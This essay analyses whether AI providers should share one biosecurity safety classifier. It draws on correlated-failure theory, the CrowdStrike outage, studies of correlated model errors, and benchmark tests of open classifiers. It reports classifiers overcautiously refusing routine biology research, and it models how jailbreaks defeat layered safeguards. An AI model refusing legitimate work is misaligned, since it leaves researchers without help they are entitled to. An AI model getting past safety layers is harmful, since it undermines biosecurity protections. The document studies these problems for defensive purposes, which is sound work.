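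In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) advised the Air Force to go ahead with the uniform desktop and add automated diversity, meaning tools that randomly alter each copy of a program without changing what it does. Windows Vista, for example, already placed parts of the operating system at random positions in memory, so an attack that relies on a fixed position usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it. They called a monoculture with automated diversity "a very sensible defense" and said the conventional view of monocultures oversimplifies and misleads.

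This remedy would be harder to apply to a biology classifier. Random changes to a program help against attacks that depend on how it runs, but not against a flaw in what it is meant to do. A classifier that has learned to treat a dangerous technique as harmless will make that mistake no matter where its data is stored in memory. To get useful diversity, providers would have to vary what each copy learns and then test each copy separately.

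Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who co-wrote the 2003 report with six others, also revised his view. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still considered monocultures dangerous but found three flaws in the argument against them. First, computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, updates and settings, which helps explain why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity is expensive, and one system secured by experts can be safer than two run by people who know less. Third, two systems are hardly more diverse than one, yet an attacker can get into the network through either.

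All three points apply to AI providers. Companies that shared a classifier could still train their models, set thresholds and check users' identities differently. A start-up without a virologist would probably do better with a good borrowed classifier than with a poor one of its own. The point about getting in through either system is the arbitrage argument again. Even Geer, in a later ACM Queue article, called it a "head-scratching question" whether having identical computers helps or harms security.

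### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 a widely shared safeguard failed without any attack. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent updates about suspicious behaviour to look for. At 04:09 UTC the company released an update that crashed computers running the software. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices. This was less than 1% of Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services.

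The update crashed only Windows machines that had a recent version of CrowdStrike's software and were online during those 78 minutes. Mac and Linux machines kept working, so an organisation with a mixture of systems would have lost only some of them. This supports Geer and colleagues' case for diversity.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definitions file, which listed 21 inputs for a new type of detection rule, and the software, which supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for months because every rule of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. One of the rules released on 19 July required a particular value for that input, so the software tried to read an input that didn't exist and Windows crashed.

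CrowdStrike had several checks in a row that could have caught the mistake, but they all missed the same case, a rule that used the 21st input. The 12 automated test cases for the new type of rule all had a wildcard in the 21st position. The stress test used a rule that matched any value. The program that validated new rules treated all 21 inputs as present. Four earlier rules had worked on customers' computers, but none of them used the 21st input either, so their success gave the company too much confidence.

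The company also had not been releasing these rules in stages. Since the outage, it has sent each new rule to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, and it lets customers decide when to install it. Providers could introduce a new version of a shared classifier the same way. They would all eventually run the same version, but an obvious fault would show up at one provider before it reached the rest.

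The CrowdStrike outage shows that a shared safeguard can fail for many users within minutes and take much longer to repair. Microsoft published instructions for fixing computers by hand, and CrowdStrike did not report about 99% of its Windows sensors back online until 29 July. The outage is weaker evidence for other parts of the monoculture argument. Nobody attacked CrowdStrike, so the outage does not show that popular safeguards attract attackers. It also does not show that customers would have had fewer crashes overall with ten competing products, since each could have released a bad update.

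### Five providers and one user

Suppose a new jailbreak has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguard at each of five AI providers. If the safeguards fail independently, getting past one doesn't change the jailbreak's chance of getting past the others. If they are identical, the jailbreak works at all five providers or at none.

If five safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), and the chance that all five fail is 0.001% (0.1⁵). If the safeguards are identical, both chances are 10%, because either all five hold or all five fail. Sharing a safeguard makes failures happen together but doesn't change their average number, which is 0.5 (5 × 0.1) in both cases.

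Which arrangement is safer depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures:

| How much harm the failures cause | Expected harm, five independent safeguards | Expected harm, five identical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit if any provider fails | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 1 unit per failure | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The square of the number of failures | 0.70 | 2.50 |
| 1 unit, but only if all five fail | 0.00001 | 0.10 |

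The top row applies to a would-be attacker who can switch providers freely and needs only one answer. Identical safeguards cut this person's chance of success from 41% to 10%, because trying another provider no longer helps. The second row applies if people stay with the provider they already use. Each then has a 10% chance, whether the safeguards are identical or different.

The monoculture argument works in the third row, where harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so five simultaneous failures do 25 times as much damage as one. Harm could grow in roughly this way if a jailbreak that worked everywhere became public. Many people might then make progress at the same time, and investigators who could follow up a few suspicious projects might be unable to handle fifty.

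The top row assumes that a shared safeguard is no easier to defeat than a separate one. Attackers would probably work harder on a shared one, which might raise its failure rate. But the rate would have to rise from 10% to more than 41% before five separate safeguards protected better against someone who needs only one answer. With two providers the break-even point is 19%, and with ten it is 65%. Sharing might also lower the failure rate, since five companies could pay for more testing together than any of them would alone.

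A shared safeguard helps much less if a lax provider stays out. Suppose four providers adopt it and the fifth lets the jailbreak through 95% of the time, about the share of restricted prompts that DeepSeek-V3.1 answered in BioTIER's tests. The jailbreak then has a 95.5% chance of working on at least one provider, compared with 96.7% if the other four had kept separate safeguards. The four companies would risk failing together for almost no reduction in arbitrage. A shared safeguard is worth much more when it replaces the laxest safeguards than when only the strict providers adopt it.

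### Barriers that an attacker must pass in turn

Sharing one safeguard becomes riskier than using different ones when an attacker has to defeat several safeguards in a row, usually called layers. Someone who gets a dangerous protocol from a chatbot may still need to order DNA, and the supplier may screen the order. One working layer is enough to stop the project, so the risk depends on the chance that they all fail.

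Suppose each of two layers fails 10% of the time. If they are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If they are identical, the second stops nothing that the first let through, and both fail 10% of the time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) extends the example to ten layers. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the layers are independent, but still 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

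Dung and Mai conclude that a protection that fails in different cases from the existing ones is often more valuable than a more reliable one that fails in the same cases. If one layer fails 10% of the time, adding an independent layer that fails 30% of the time lowers the chance of total failure to 3%, while adding a copy of the first leaves it at 10%. Their paper is about methods of aligning AI systems (making them behave as intended), not biosecurity safeguards. They compared seven methods by reasoning about where each might fail, and tentatively found that many of the weaknesses overlap.

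A company can weaken its overall protection while improving every layer. Suppose it uses one classifier for requests and a different one for answers, each missing 10% of harmful cases independently, so that 1% get past both. It then buys a better classifier that misses only 8% and uses it in both places. If the same cases get past it each time, 8% now get through. Similarly, in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, a more accurate tool can lead to worse overall results when employers share it.

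AI companies that share a safeguard with each other could also end up sharing it with DNA suppliers. If they all worked from the same list of dangerous techniques and sequences, someone who got past a chatbot with a technique missing from the list would be more likely to get past a DNA supplier too. So even if chatbots should have a common safeguard, it may be unwise to extend it to DNA suppliers.

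Diverse layers wrongly block more requests from legitimate users than identical layers do, because a harmless request has to pass every layer and different layers make different mistakes. If two classifiers each wrongly block 3% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they block 5.9%, compared with 3% for two identical classifiers.

### Cases that are hard for every safeguard

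Real safeguards usually fall somewhere between identical and independent. Classifiers built by two companies with no contact can still miss the same requests, because some requests are hard for anyone to judge. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied the same problem in software at NASA. Engineers hoped to make critical software, such as flight controls, more reliable by having several teams write separate versions of the same program and using the majority output. They often assumed in their calculations that the versions would fail independently.

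In Eckhardt and Lee's model, a large population of teams could write the same program, and the difficulty of an input, θ (theta), is the proportion of those teams whose program would fail on it. For AI safeguards, the input is a dangerous request, and θ is the chance that a randomly chosen team's classifier would miss it.

Now choose two teams independently. On a particular case, the chance that both fail is θ × θ, or θ². The overall chance of joint failure is the average of θ² across all cases, written E[θ²]. Someone who assumed independence would take the average failure rate, E[θ], and square it. The two results differ by the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from case to case:

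E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Variance is never negative, so assuming independence underestimates joint failures unless every case is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. The two conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time overall. If the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses, but the true figure is 26% because the same condition affects both coins.

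The difference can be much larger, for example when 90% of dangerous requests are easy to recognise (θ = 0.01) and the other 10% are hard (θ = 0.5).

- The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, or 5.9%.
- Independence predicts joint failure in 0.059² = 0.0035, or 0.35% of cases.
- The actual figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, or 2.5%.

Two separately built classifiers thus fail together about seven times as often as they would if their failures were independent, almost always on hard requests. A different second classifier is still worth having, because two copies of the same one would fail together on 5.9% of requests, but it helps much less than it would if the joint failure rate were the 0.35% expected under independence.

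The same assumptions change the comparison between five providers:

| | If failures were independent | Separately built, with some hard cases | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two layers fail | 0.35% | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| At least one of five providers fails | 26% | 14% | 5.9% |
| All five providers fail | 0.00007% | 0.31% | 5.9% |

Hard cases reduce both the benefit of diversity between layers and the harm of diversity between providers. When one provider misses a request, others often miss it too, so a user gains less by switching. This weakens the case for sharing one safeguard among providers. A shared classifier would be worse than five separate ones once its failure rate passed 14%, rather than the 26% that would apply if the five failed independently. Extra attention from attackers could more plausibly raise the rate from 5.9% to 14% than to 26%.

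Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from ordinary use, but an attacker looks for the hard ones. If every request came from the hard group, two separately built layers would both fail on 25% of requests, and at least one of five providers would fail on 97%. Average failure rates on ordinary requests can therefore make a set of safeguards look much stronger than it would be against a persistent attacker.

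Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they invented plausible values. In one of their examples, five programs voting together would fail less than once in a billion runs if their failures were independent, but under their model it takes seventeen programs to reach that rate. They also show that adding programs can make a majority vote less reliable if most teams get certain inputs wrong. That doesn't happen when any single layer can block a request, because adding a layer can't increase the number of harmful requests that get through.

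Teams can do better by deliberately using different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case, where what is hard for one team may be easy for another. Suppose that two classifiers each miss half of a hard 10% of requests, as before, but that their hard requests are different. Each still fails on 5.9% of requests overall, but both fail on only 0.11%, which is less than if their failures were independent.

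Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies these ideas to AI systems that write and check software. The chance that both systems fail is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of their failures, which is positive when they tend to fail on the same cases and negative when they tend to fail on different ones. Ghanem lists several possible causes of positive covariance, including shared training data, a common base model, similar safety training and the same tools. Buying from a different vendor removes only some of these, because vendors often train on overlapping public data. A check that works differently, such as a fixed rule instead of a trained model, can be more independent for the faults it covers. The correlation between failures of real AI safeguards has to be measured.

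### Repair time and safe fallbacks

How long a failure lasts also matters. Suppose attackers break each of five separate safeguards once a year, at unrelated times, and each provider takes ten days to repair its own. At least one provider is then vulnerable on about 47 days of the year. A shared safeguard that attackers also break once a year, and that also takes ten days to repair, is vulnerable on only ten days.

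Now suppose that attackers break the shared safeguard twice a year because it is a more valuable target, and that each repair takes 25 days because all five companies have to test and approve it. Every provider is then vulnerable for 50 days a year. Neither change alone would have made the shared safeguard riskier than several different ones, since two ten-day repairs add up to 20 days and one slow repair takes 25. A shared safeguard therefore needs a quick way to install repairs, and a provider that finds a weakness should be able to fix it without waiting for the others.

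Providers can probably recover from a bad classifier update faster than CrowdStrike's customers could repair their computers, because the classifier runs on the provider's own servers and can be rolled back to the previous version. But a new jailbreak may defeat every existing version, and then someone has to train a better one. Even a fast repair can't take back a dangerous answer that a user has already received.

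Eckhardt and Lee assumed that a failed system had no safe state to return to. An AI provider often has one. If its biology classifier stops working, it can refuse the riskier biology questions until the classifier is running again. With a shared classifier, every provider might have to do this at the same time, which would interrupt a lot of legitimate research but would not help an attacker.

This fallback depends on somebody noticing the failure. A crashed classifier is easy to notice, but one that misses a new jailbreak appears to be working normally. Using different classifiers gives providers another way to detect such misses, because they can investigate requests that one classifier blocks and another allows. Identical classifiers would not produce these disagreements.

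The monoculture argument is therefore a good reason against using the same classifier or list of dangers at successive barriers, and against a shared safeguard that is slow to repair or has no safe fallback when it fails. But it gives rival chatbot providers little reason to keep different safeguards if a harmful user needs an answer from only one of them and every capable provider would adopt the shared safeguard. If a capable provider with lax safeguards doesn't adopt it, the choice between shared and separate safeguards makes little difference to that user.

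## Evidence that separately built safeguards fail on the same cases

If safeguards from different companies already miss the same requests, providers that adopt a common one give up less independence than it seems. Eckhardt and Lee's model explains how separately built systems could fail on the same cases, but they had to invent its numbers. Other researchers have since measured these shared failures, mostly in computer programs and in language models answering exam questions. For biology there are only two small pieces of evidence.

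### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known experiment is reported in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, write the same Pascal program without discussing it with each other. The program examined simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program because a common set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

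They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong or if it crashed. Even by this strict standard, six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have coincided on about 127 inputs, roughly a tenth of the actual number.

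The overlap varied widely between pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. Since the Irvine program failed only 936 times in a million, chance alone would probably have produced no shared failures. By contrast, the two universities' least reliable programs shared 52 failures, when about 22 would be expected by chance.

Knight and Leveson found that students who had never spoken to each other made the same mistakes in their programs. About half of the 45 faults they found involved two or more programs. In one case, students had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one of them forgot a possible arrangement of the points. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

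A shared mistake does not always produce shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it caused more than one program to fail on the same input only eight times. Two classifiers might likewise share a misconception about an area of virology and still disagree about most requests in that area.

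Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize their result. They had tested versions of only one short program, each between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. They noted, however, that the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the common mistakes too. Advocates of writing several versions attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it. The original paper claimed only that several versions may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that they are useless.

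*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites later experiments by Cai and others in which better training and a more stable specification greatly reduced coincident failures. So the tenfold excess reported in 1986 can't be assumed to apply to AI safeguards.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code, in place of students. They gave the 1986 specification to five agents, which used 23 language models in total, and asked each model for three versions, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

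| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |

The agents wrote better programs than the students, but the agents' programs still failed together almost four times as often as they would if failures were independent. The excess was much larger within a single language. The 13 Pascal programs failed together on 419 inputs, compared with about three expected under independence.

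Most of the failures came from one geometrical error. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Similarly, developers who build classifiers separately from the same taxonomy may misread an unclear entry in the same way, which could make their classifiers fail on the same cases.

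Using another company's agent reduced shared failures only slightly. Ron and colleagues compared the 21 imperfect programs in pairs. They found that 34 of the 52 pairs written by the same agent (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of the 158 pairs written by different agents (55%). Changing the programming language also made little difference.

Ron and colleagues still consider the approach useful, because taking the majority answer of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of the original average came from one very poor program that failed 10,469 times, and the other two programs in a group can easily outvote it. The worst group of three failed on 419 inputs. About 32% of the groups failed at all, and if each of those had failed on 419 inputs, the average would be about 132, almost the same as the observed 131. Voting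 thus removed the mistakes that individual programs made alone but had almost no effect on the one they shared.

The experiment covers a single specification, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. They also calculated how much of the theoretical benefit of diversity is achieved in practice, which is more useful for choosing between shared and separate safeguards.

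Their measure is the improvement a group of programs achieves over its average member, divided by the improvement it would achieve if the programs failed independently. A ratio of 1 means the group gains as much as it would with independent failures, and a ratio of 0 means the extra programs add nothing, as with exact copies. The ratio was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. When a single model wrote all the programs in a group, it fell below 0.3. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, but would have raised it to about 95% if their failures had been independent.

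Much of the independence that providers might fear losing is therefore already missing, at least in code. The rest still has some value, because groups with different models did clearly better than groups from one model. Nogueira and colleagues also inspected the faulty programs by hand and found that programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault, so tests can make programs look more different than they are.

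These voting results apply only loosely to safety layers, which don't vote. Almeida and colleagues studied a closer case, in which a pair of programs fails only if both fail. For three programming problems, they collected old human solutions from an online contest site and generated new ones with 14 language models. Pairing different programs improved reliability, particularly when the two came from different sources, but the gain depended on the problem, the programming language and the settings used to generate the code.

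### Language models that make the same mistakes

Many safety classifiers are language models, so evidence about language models' errors is more relevant here than evidence about code. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models, mainly using two public leaderboards that record each model's answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

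| | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, if models guessed at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer, observed average | 42.3% | 60% |

On the second leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A customer who bought both would have gained almost no diversity.

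More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether the same company had made them. On the second leaderboard, if both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13 percentage points more often when both were wrong. Coming from the same company added only two points. On the first leaderboard, accuracy added about five points and a common company added nearly seven. Ghanem cites a study by Goel and colleagues that corrected for chance agreement and also found that more capable models made more correlated errors.

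This has at least two possible explanations. Developers may be converging on similar training data and methods, in which case their safeguards will probably converge too. Or the better models may get the easy questions right, so that their remaining errors are on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others and that their measure ignores this. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models' errors look correlated, because the models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

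Models can fail together less often even as their errors become more correlated. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong and are both wrong on 8%. Their successors each get 5% wrong and are both wrong on 4%. The newer models share 80% of their errors, up from 40%, but they are both wrong on half as many questions.

Kim and colleagues' measure also doesn't transfer directly to classifiers. A classifier can only allow or block a request, so two classifiers that both misjudge it always make the same mistake. The relevant figure is how often both are wrong, which the measure leaves out by design. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) does report how often models are wrong together. In one comparison, all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. If each model had been wrong 60% of the time and their errors had been independent, they would almost certainly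 not have all missed even one question.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports results for 15 models on the same legal test. The best model scored 90.5%, but a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%, because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. For 98.4% of the questions, however, at least one model was right.

This last figure is the relevant one for safety layers, because any single layer can block a request. It is of little use for an exam, where nobody knows which model to believe. If classifiers behaved like these models, layering them would stop nearly all harmful requests despite their correlated errors.

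Kim and colleagues also measured how often separate models reject the same person, by simulating employers who screen job applicants with language models. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen model ranked highest. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the difference may not all be error.

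### Six open classifiers and 73 biology tasks

The most direct evidence about biology classifiers comes from LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, published in August 2026. LatchBio sells data-analysis software to biology laboratories, so its customers lose time when a safeguard refuses their work. The company tested six classifiers that anyone can download on 73 tasks from its own benchmark, BioSecBench-Refusal. Of these tasks, 33 concealed a biological threat and 40 were routine research. The company ran each classifier three times on each task and used the majority result.

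LatchBio reports both kinds of error for four of the classifiers:

| Classifier | Threats caught | Routine tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest setting | 24% | more than half |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

A classifier that refused 55% of all tasks at random would catch about 55% of the threats. Llama Guard 4 did somewhat better than random refusal, and the other three did slightly or much worse. (LatchBio also gives Nemotron an overall accuracy of roughly 28%, but the rates in the table imply about 52%.) Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral had released days earlier, rated the routine tasks as more dangerous on average than the threats.

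The classifiers often refused the same legitimate work. Five of the six refused a toolkit for engineering *Salmonella* genomes, a gene drive against malaria, a mouse model of multiple sclerosis and a study of how a meningitis virus binds to cells. Four refused an Ebola diagnostic test.

LatchBio does not say how many such coincidences to expect by chance, but its figures allow an estimate. Llama Guard 4 refused 22 of the 40 routine tasks, Qwen3Guard 14, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard 11 each, and Nemotron about five. If the classifiers erred independently at these rates, about one of the 40 tasks would be refused by five or more of them, even if Shieldstral refused everything. In fact, at least four were. The sample is small, so this is only rough evidence of shared errors, but it is consistent with the studies of code and exam questions.

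LatchBio suspects that the classifiers react to the names of well-known diseases and technologies rather than to what the task involves. The labels on their refusals support this. Llama Guard 4 applied its label for weapons of mass destruction 34 times to legitimate research and only three times to real threats. It caught most threats under a label for the misuse of computer code. Qwen3Guard classed the malaria gene drive as sexual content. If separate developers' classifiers all learn to associate disease names with danger, they will refuse the same researchers even though nobody coordinated them.

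The test provides less evidence about missed threats, which matter more for security. LatchBio does not report how many of the 33 threats got past all six classifiers. The number could be anywhere from zero to eight, because Llama Guard 4 missed only eight. Weak classifiers can also miss many of the same threats without being correlated. Nemotron missed 91% of the threats and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 76%, so even if their errors were independent, we would expect about 69% of the threats to get past both.

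There are other reasons not to put much weight on the results. With only 33 threats tested, Llama Guard 4's true detection rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 89%. Many of the classifiers were built to catch harmful content in general, and only Llama Guard 4's rules explicitly mention biological weapons. LatchBio concedes that the tasks fall outside some classifiers' training, but argues that a safety classifier should cover biological weapons anyway. It gave a biosecurity policy to the two classifiers that accept one, while the other four used their own rules. It also had to paste long data files into the requests, and WildGuard sometimes responded with repetitive nonsense.

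The results also do not describe the safeguards of the large developers, as LatchBio points out. In an earlier test with the same benchmark, however, LatchBio found that the systems of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine tasks more often than tasks with a hidden threat. The four companies' separately built safeguards thus erred in the same direction, but a comparison of averages cannot show whether they erred on the same tasks.

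### A common weakness in DNA screening

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Wittmann and colleagues reported that several vendors' separate tools for screening DNA orders all failed to reliably recognise the same class of potentially dangerous orders.

Wittmann and colleagues handled the discovery much as security researchers handle a serious software flaw. They told those who could fix it before telling the public, worked with vendors on a repair, and restricted access to their most sensitive data. The repair greatly improved detection but did not make it perfect.

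Both sides of the argument about uniformity can use this case. Those who favour a shared safeguard can argue that separate development gave less protection than one might expect, since the vendors did the work of building different tools and the tools still shared a weakness. Once researchers had found it, a coordinated effort could fix several products without each vendor having to discover the problem alone.

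Defenders of diverse safeguards can answer that the failure shows what happens when a whole industry relies on similar methods. A malicious customer who had found the weakness first might have been able to order from any of several suppliers. A tool that worked on a different principle might have caught the orders that the others missed.

The case also shows that companies can share a repair without sharing a product. The vendors kept their own software and could test the change before adopting it. They could fix a known flaw quickly, which is one of the main benefits of a common safeguard, while keeping whatever differences existed between their tools. But somebody had to look for a common weakness, and there had to be a confidential way to tell every vendor about it.

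### The missing measurement for deployed safeguards

Nobody has published the joint failure rate of the large developers' biology classifiers, meaning the share of harmful requests that get past two or more of them. There are hints that this rate is higher than it would be if the classifiers failed independently. RefusalBench found that models from four companies refused similar prompts, and the July results from BioTIER allow a rough calculation for the most widely used closed models.

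If the four models in that test had refused restricted prompts independently, at their measured rates, a user who tried each model in turn would have got an answer to about 75% of them. The true figure was around 60%, so the four systems let through the same prompts more often than chance predicts. (The 60% counts a prompt as refused only after seven refusals in ten runs. Counting the individual rates in the same way would probably raise the 75% and widen the gap.)

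This overlap may arise without shared blind spots if the developers agree on which topics are most dangerous but differ in how dangerous a topic must be before their models refuse. Many of the restricted prompts concern dual-use research, which a company may have decided to allow. The prompts were also direct, undisguised questions, so they provide little evidence about what happens when someone tries to get around the safeguards.

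There is less evidence about attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported a method that worked against the safeguards of two large developers. An attacker can adjust such a method to each target, so its success is weaker evidence of a common flaw than a single request that defeated both would be.

To measure joint failure properly, a tester would give every developer's system the same harmful requests, including disguised ones, and record each system's verdict separately. Ghanem proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the failures were independent. If one classifier misses 10% of harmful requests, another misses 5% and both miss 2%, the ratio is 4, because the expected rate is 0.5%. The same calculation for researchers' legitimate requests would show how much more often two systems block the same request than they would if their errors were independent.

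The tester would need the developers' help, since an outsider usually cannot tell whether a classifier, the model or some other filter refused a request. Each developer knows its own misses but not its rivals'. The full results would also be dangerous to publish, because they would list requests that get past every developer's safeguards. A trusted evaluator could release the ratios and keep the requests confidential.

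Even then, the test would have to be large. If none of 33 harmful requests got past two classifiers, the true rate of joint failure could still be as high as about 9%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 harmful requests with no joint failures. Butler and Finelli similarly argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that aviation and other life-critical software must fail so rarely that no experiment can justify assuming separately written programs fail independently.

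Providers do not need that much precision to choose between a shared classifier and separate ones. In the earlier example with five providers, a shared classifier becomes worse than separate ones at a miss rate between 5.9% and 26%, depending on how often the separate ones fail together. A test with a few thousand requests would show roughly where in that range real safeguards lie.

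## Legitimate researchers refused by every provider

Separate safeguards can wrongly refuse the same people, just as they can miss the same threats. A researcher refused by one provider loses a few minutes if another will help, but has to do without AI if none will. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) use the term "outcome homogenization" for cases where the same individuals or groups get a negative outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. Their main example is hiring, where they report that 700 companies relied on software from one vendor, HireVue. If such software misjudges an applicant, that person may get no interview anywhere.

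Some people and requests should be refused everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues mention would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam, and every provider should likewise refuse to explain how to make a virus more transmissible. Uniform refusal is a problem when the request is legitimate.

### Four providers and the same request

Suppose four providers each wrongly refuse 20% of legitimate biology requests. If their errors are independent, all four will refuse the same request 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴), or 16 out of every 10,000 legitimate requests. If they use the same classifier with the same threshold, all four will refuse the same request 20% of the time, or 2,000 out of every 10,000. A regulator who audited the providers one at a time would see no difference, because each provider's error rate is 20% in both cases.

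Bommasani and colleagues measure homogenization with the same kind of ratio that Ghanem proposes for joint failures. For the shared classifier, the ratio is 125 (20% divided by 0.16%).

Real providers' refusals fall somewhere between independent and identical, because separately built safeguards share errors. Suppose a fifth of legitimate requests contain alarming words, and each provider refuses 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Each provider still refuses 20% of legitimate requests overall, but all four refuse the same 8.2%. Moving to a shared classifier would then raise the share refused by every provider from 8.2% to 20%, which is a real harm but a much smaller increase than the one from 0.16% under independent refusals.

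Commercial AI products often make errors on the same inputs. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined products from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others on 11 datasets. Three products were tested on each dataset, classifying the sentiment of texts, the emotions on faces, or spoken commands. Depending on the dataset, all three were wrong on 0.2% to 18% of the items, which was often about half the error rate of the best product. On one set of 12,000 texts, the products had error rates of 11%, 15% and 18%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 0.3% of the texts, but they were all wrong on 6.5%.

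Improvements to individual products did little to help the people whom every product failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system corrected 303 of its errors on those texts, and at least one competitor had already been right in all 303 cases. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, only 10% were on items that both competitors got wrong, although such items made up 27% of the possible improvements.

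Something similar could happen with biology filters. Anthropic's September 2026 announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, says the filters on its Fable models now fire 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. That helps students and patients, who could probably have found answers elsewhere. Fable still sends questions about life-science research and development to Anthropic's Opus models.

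Providers can refuse the same people without sharing a whole classifier. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made models more likely to fail the same individuals. Sharing a foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers adapt for particular tasks) had mixed effects. Outcomes were more uniform when developers trained only a small final layer on top of the foundation model than when they adjusted the whole model. None of these experiments involved biology, but they suggest that a common set of labelled example requests could make providers' refusals more alike even if each trained its own classifier.

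### When a uniform rule wrongs someone

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, ask whether an arbitrary decision wrongs the person it affects. They call a selection rule arbitrary if it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. A lender with such a rule loses money by turning away good customers, but in their view it does not wrong them, because a decision-maker has no duty to strangers to pursue its own interests efficiently. (Racial discrimination is wrong for other reasons.) One mistaken rejection does not make a rule arbitrary either. The applicant would have to show that the lender could have used a better rule.

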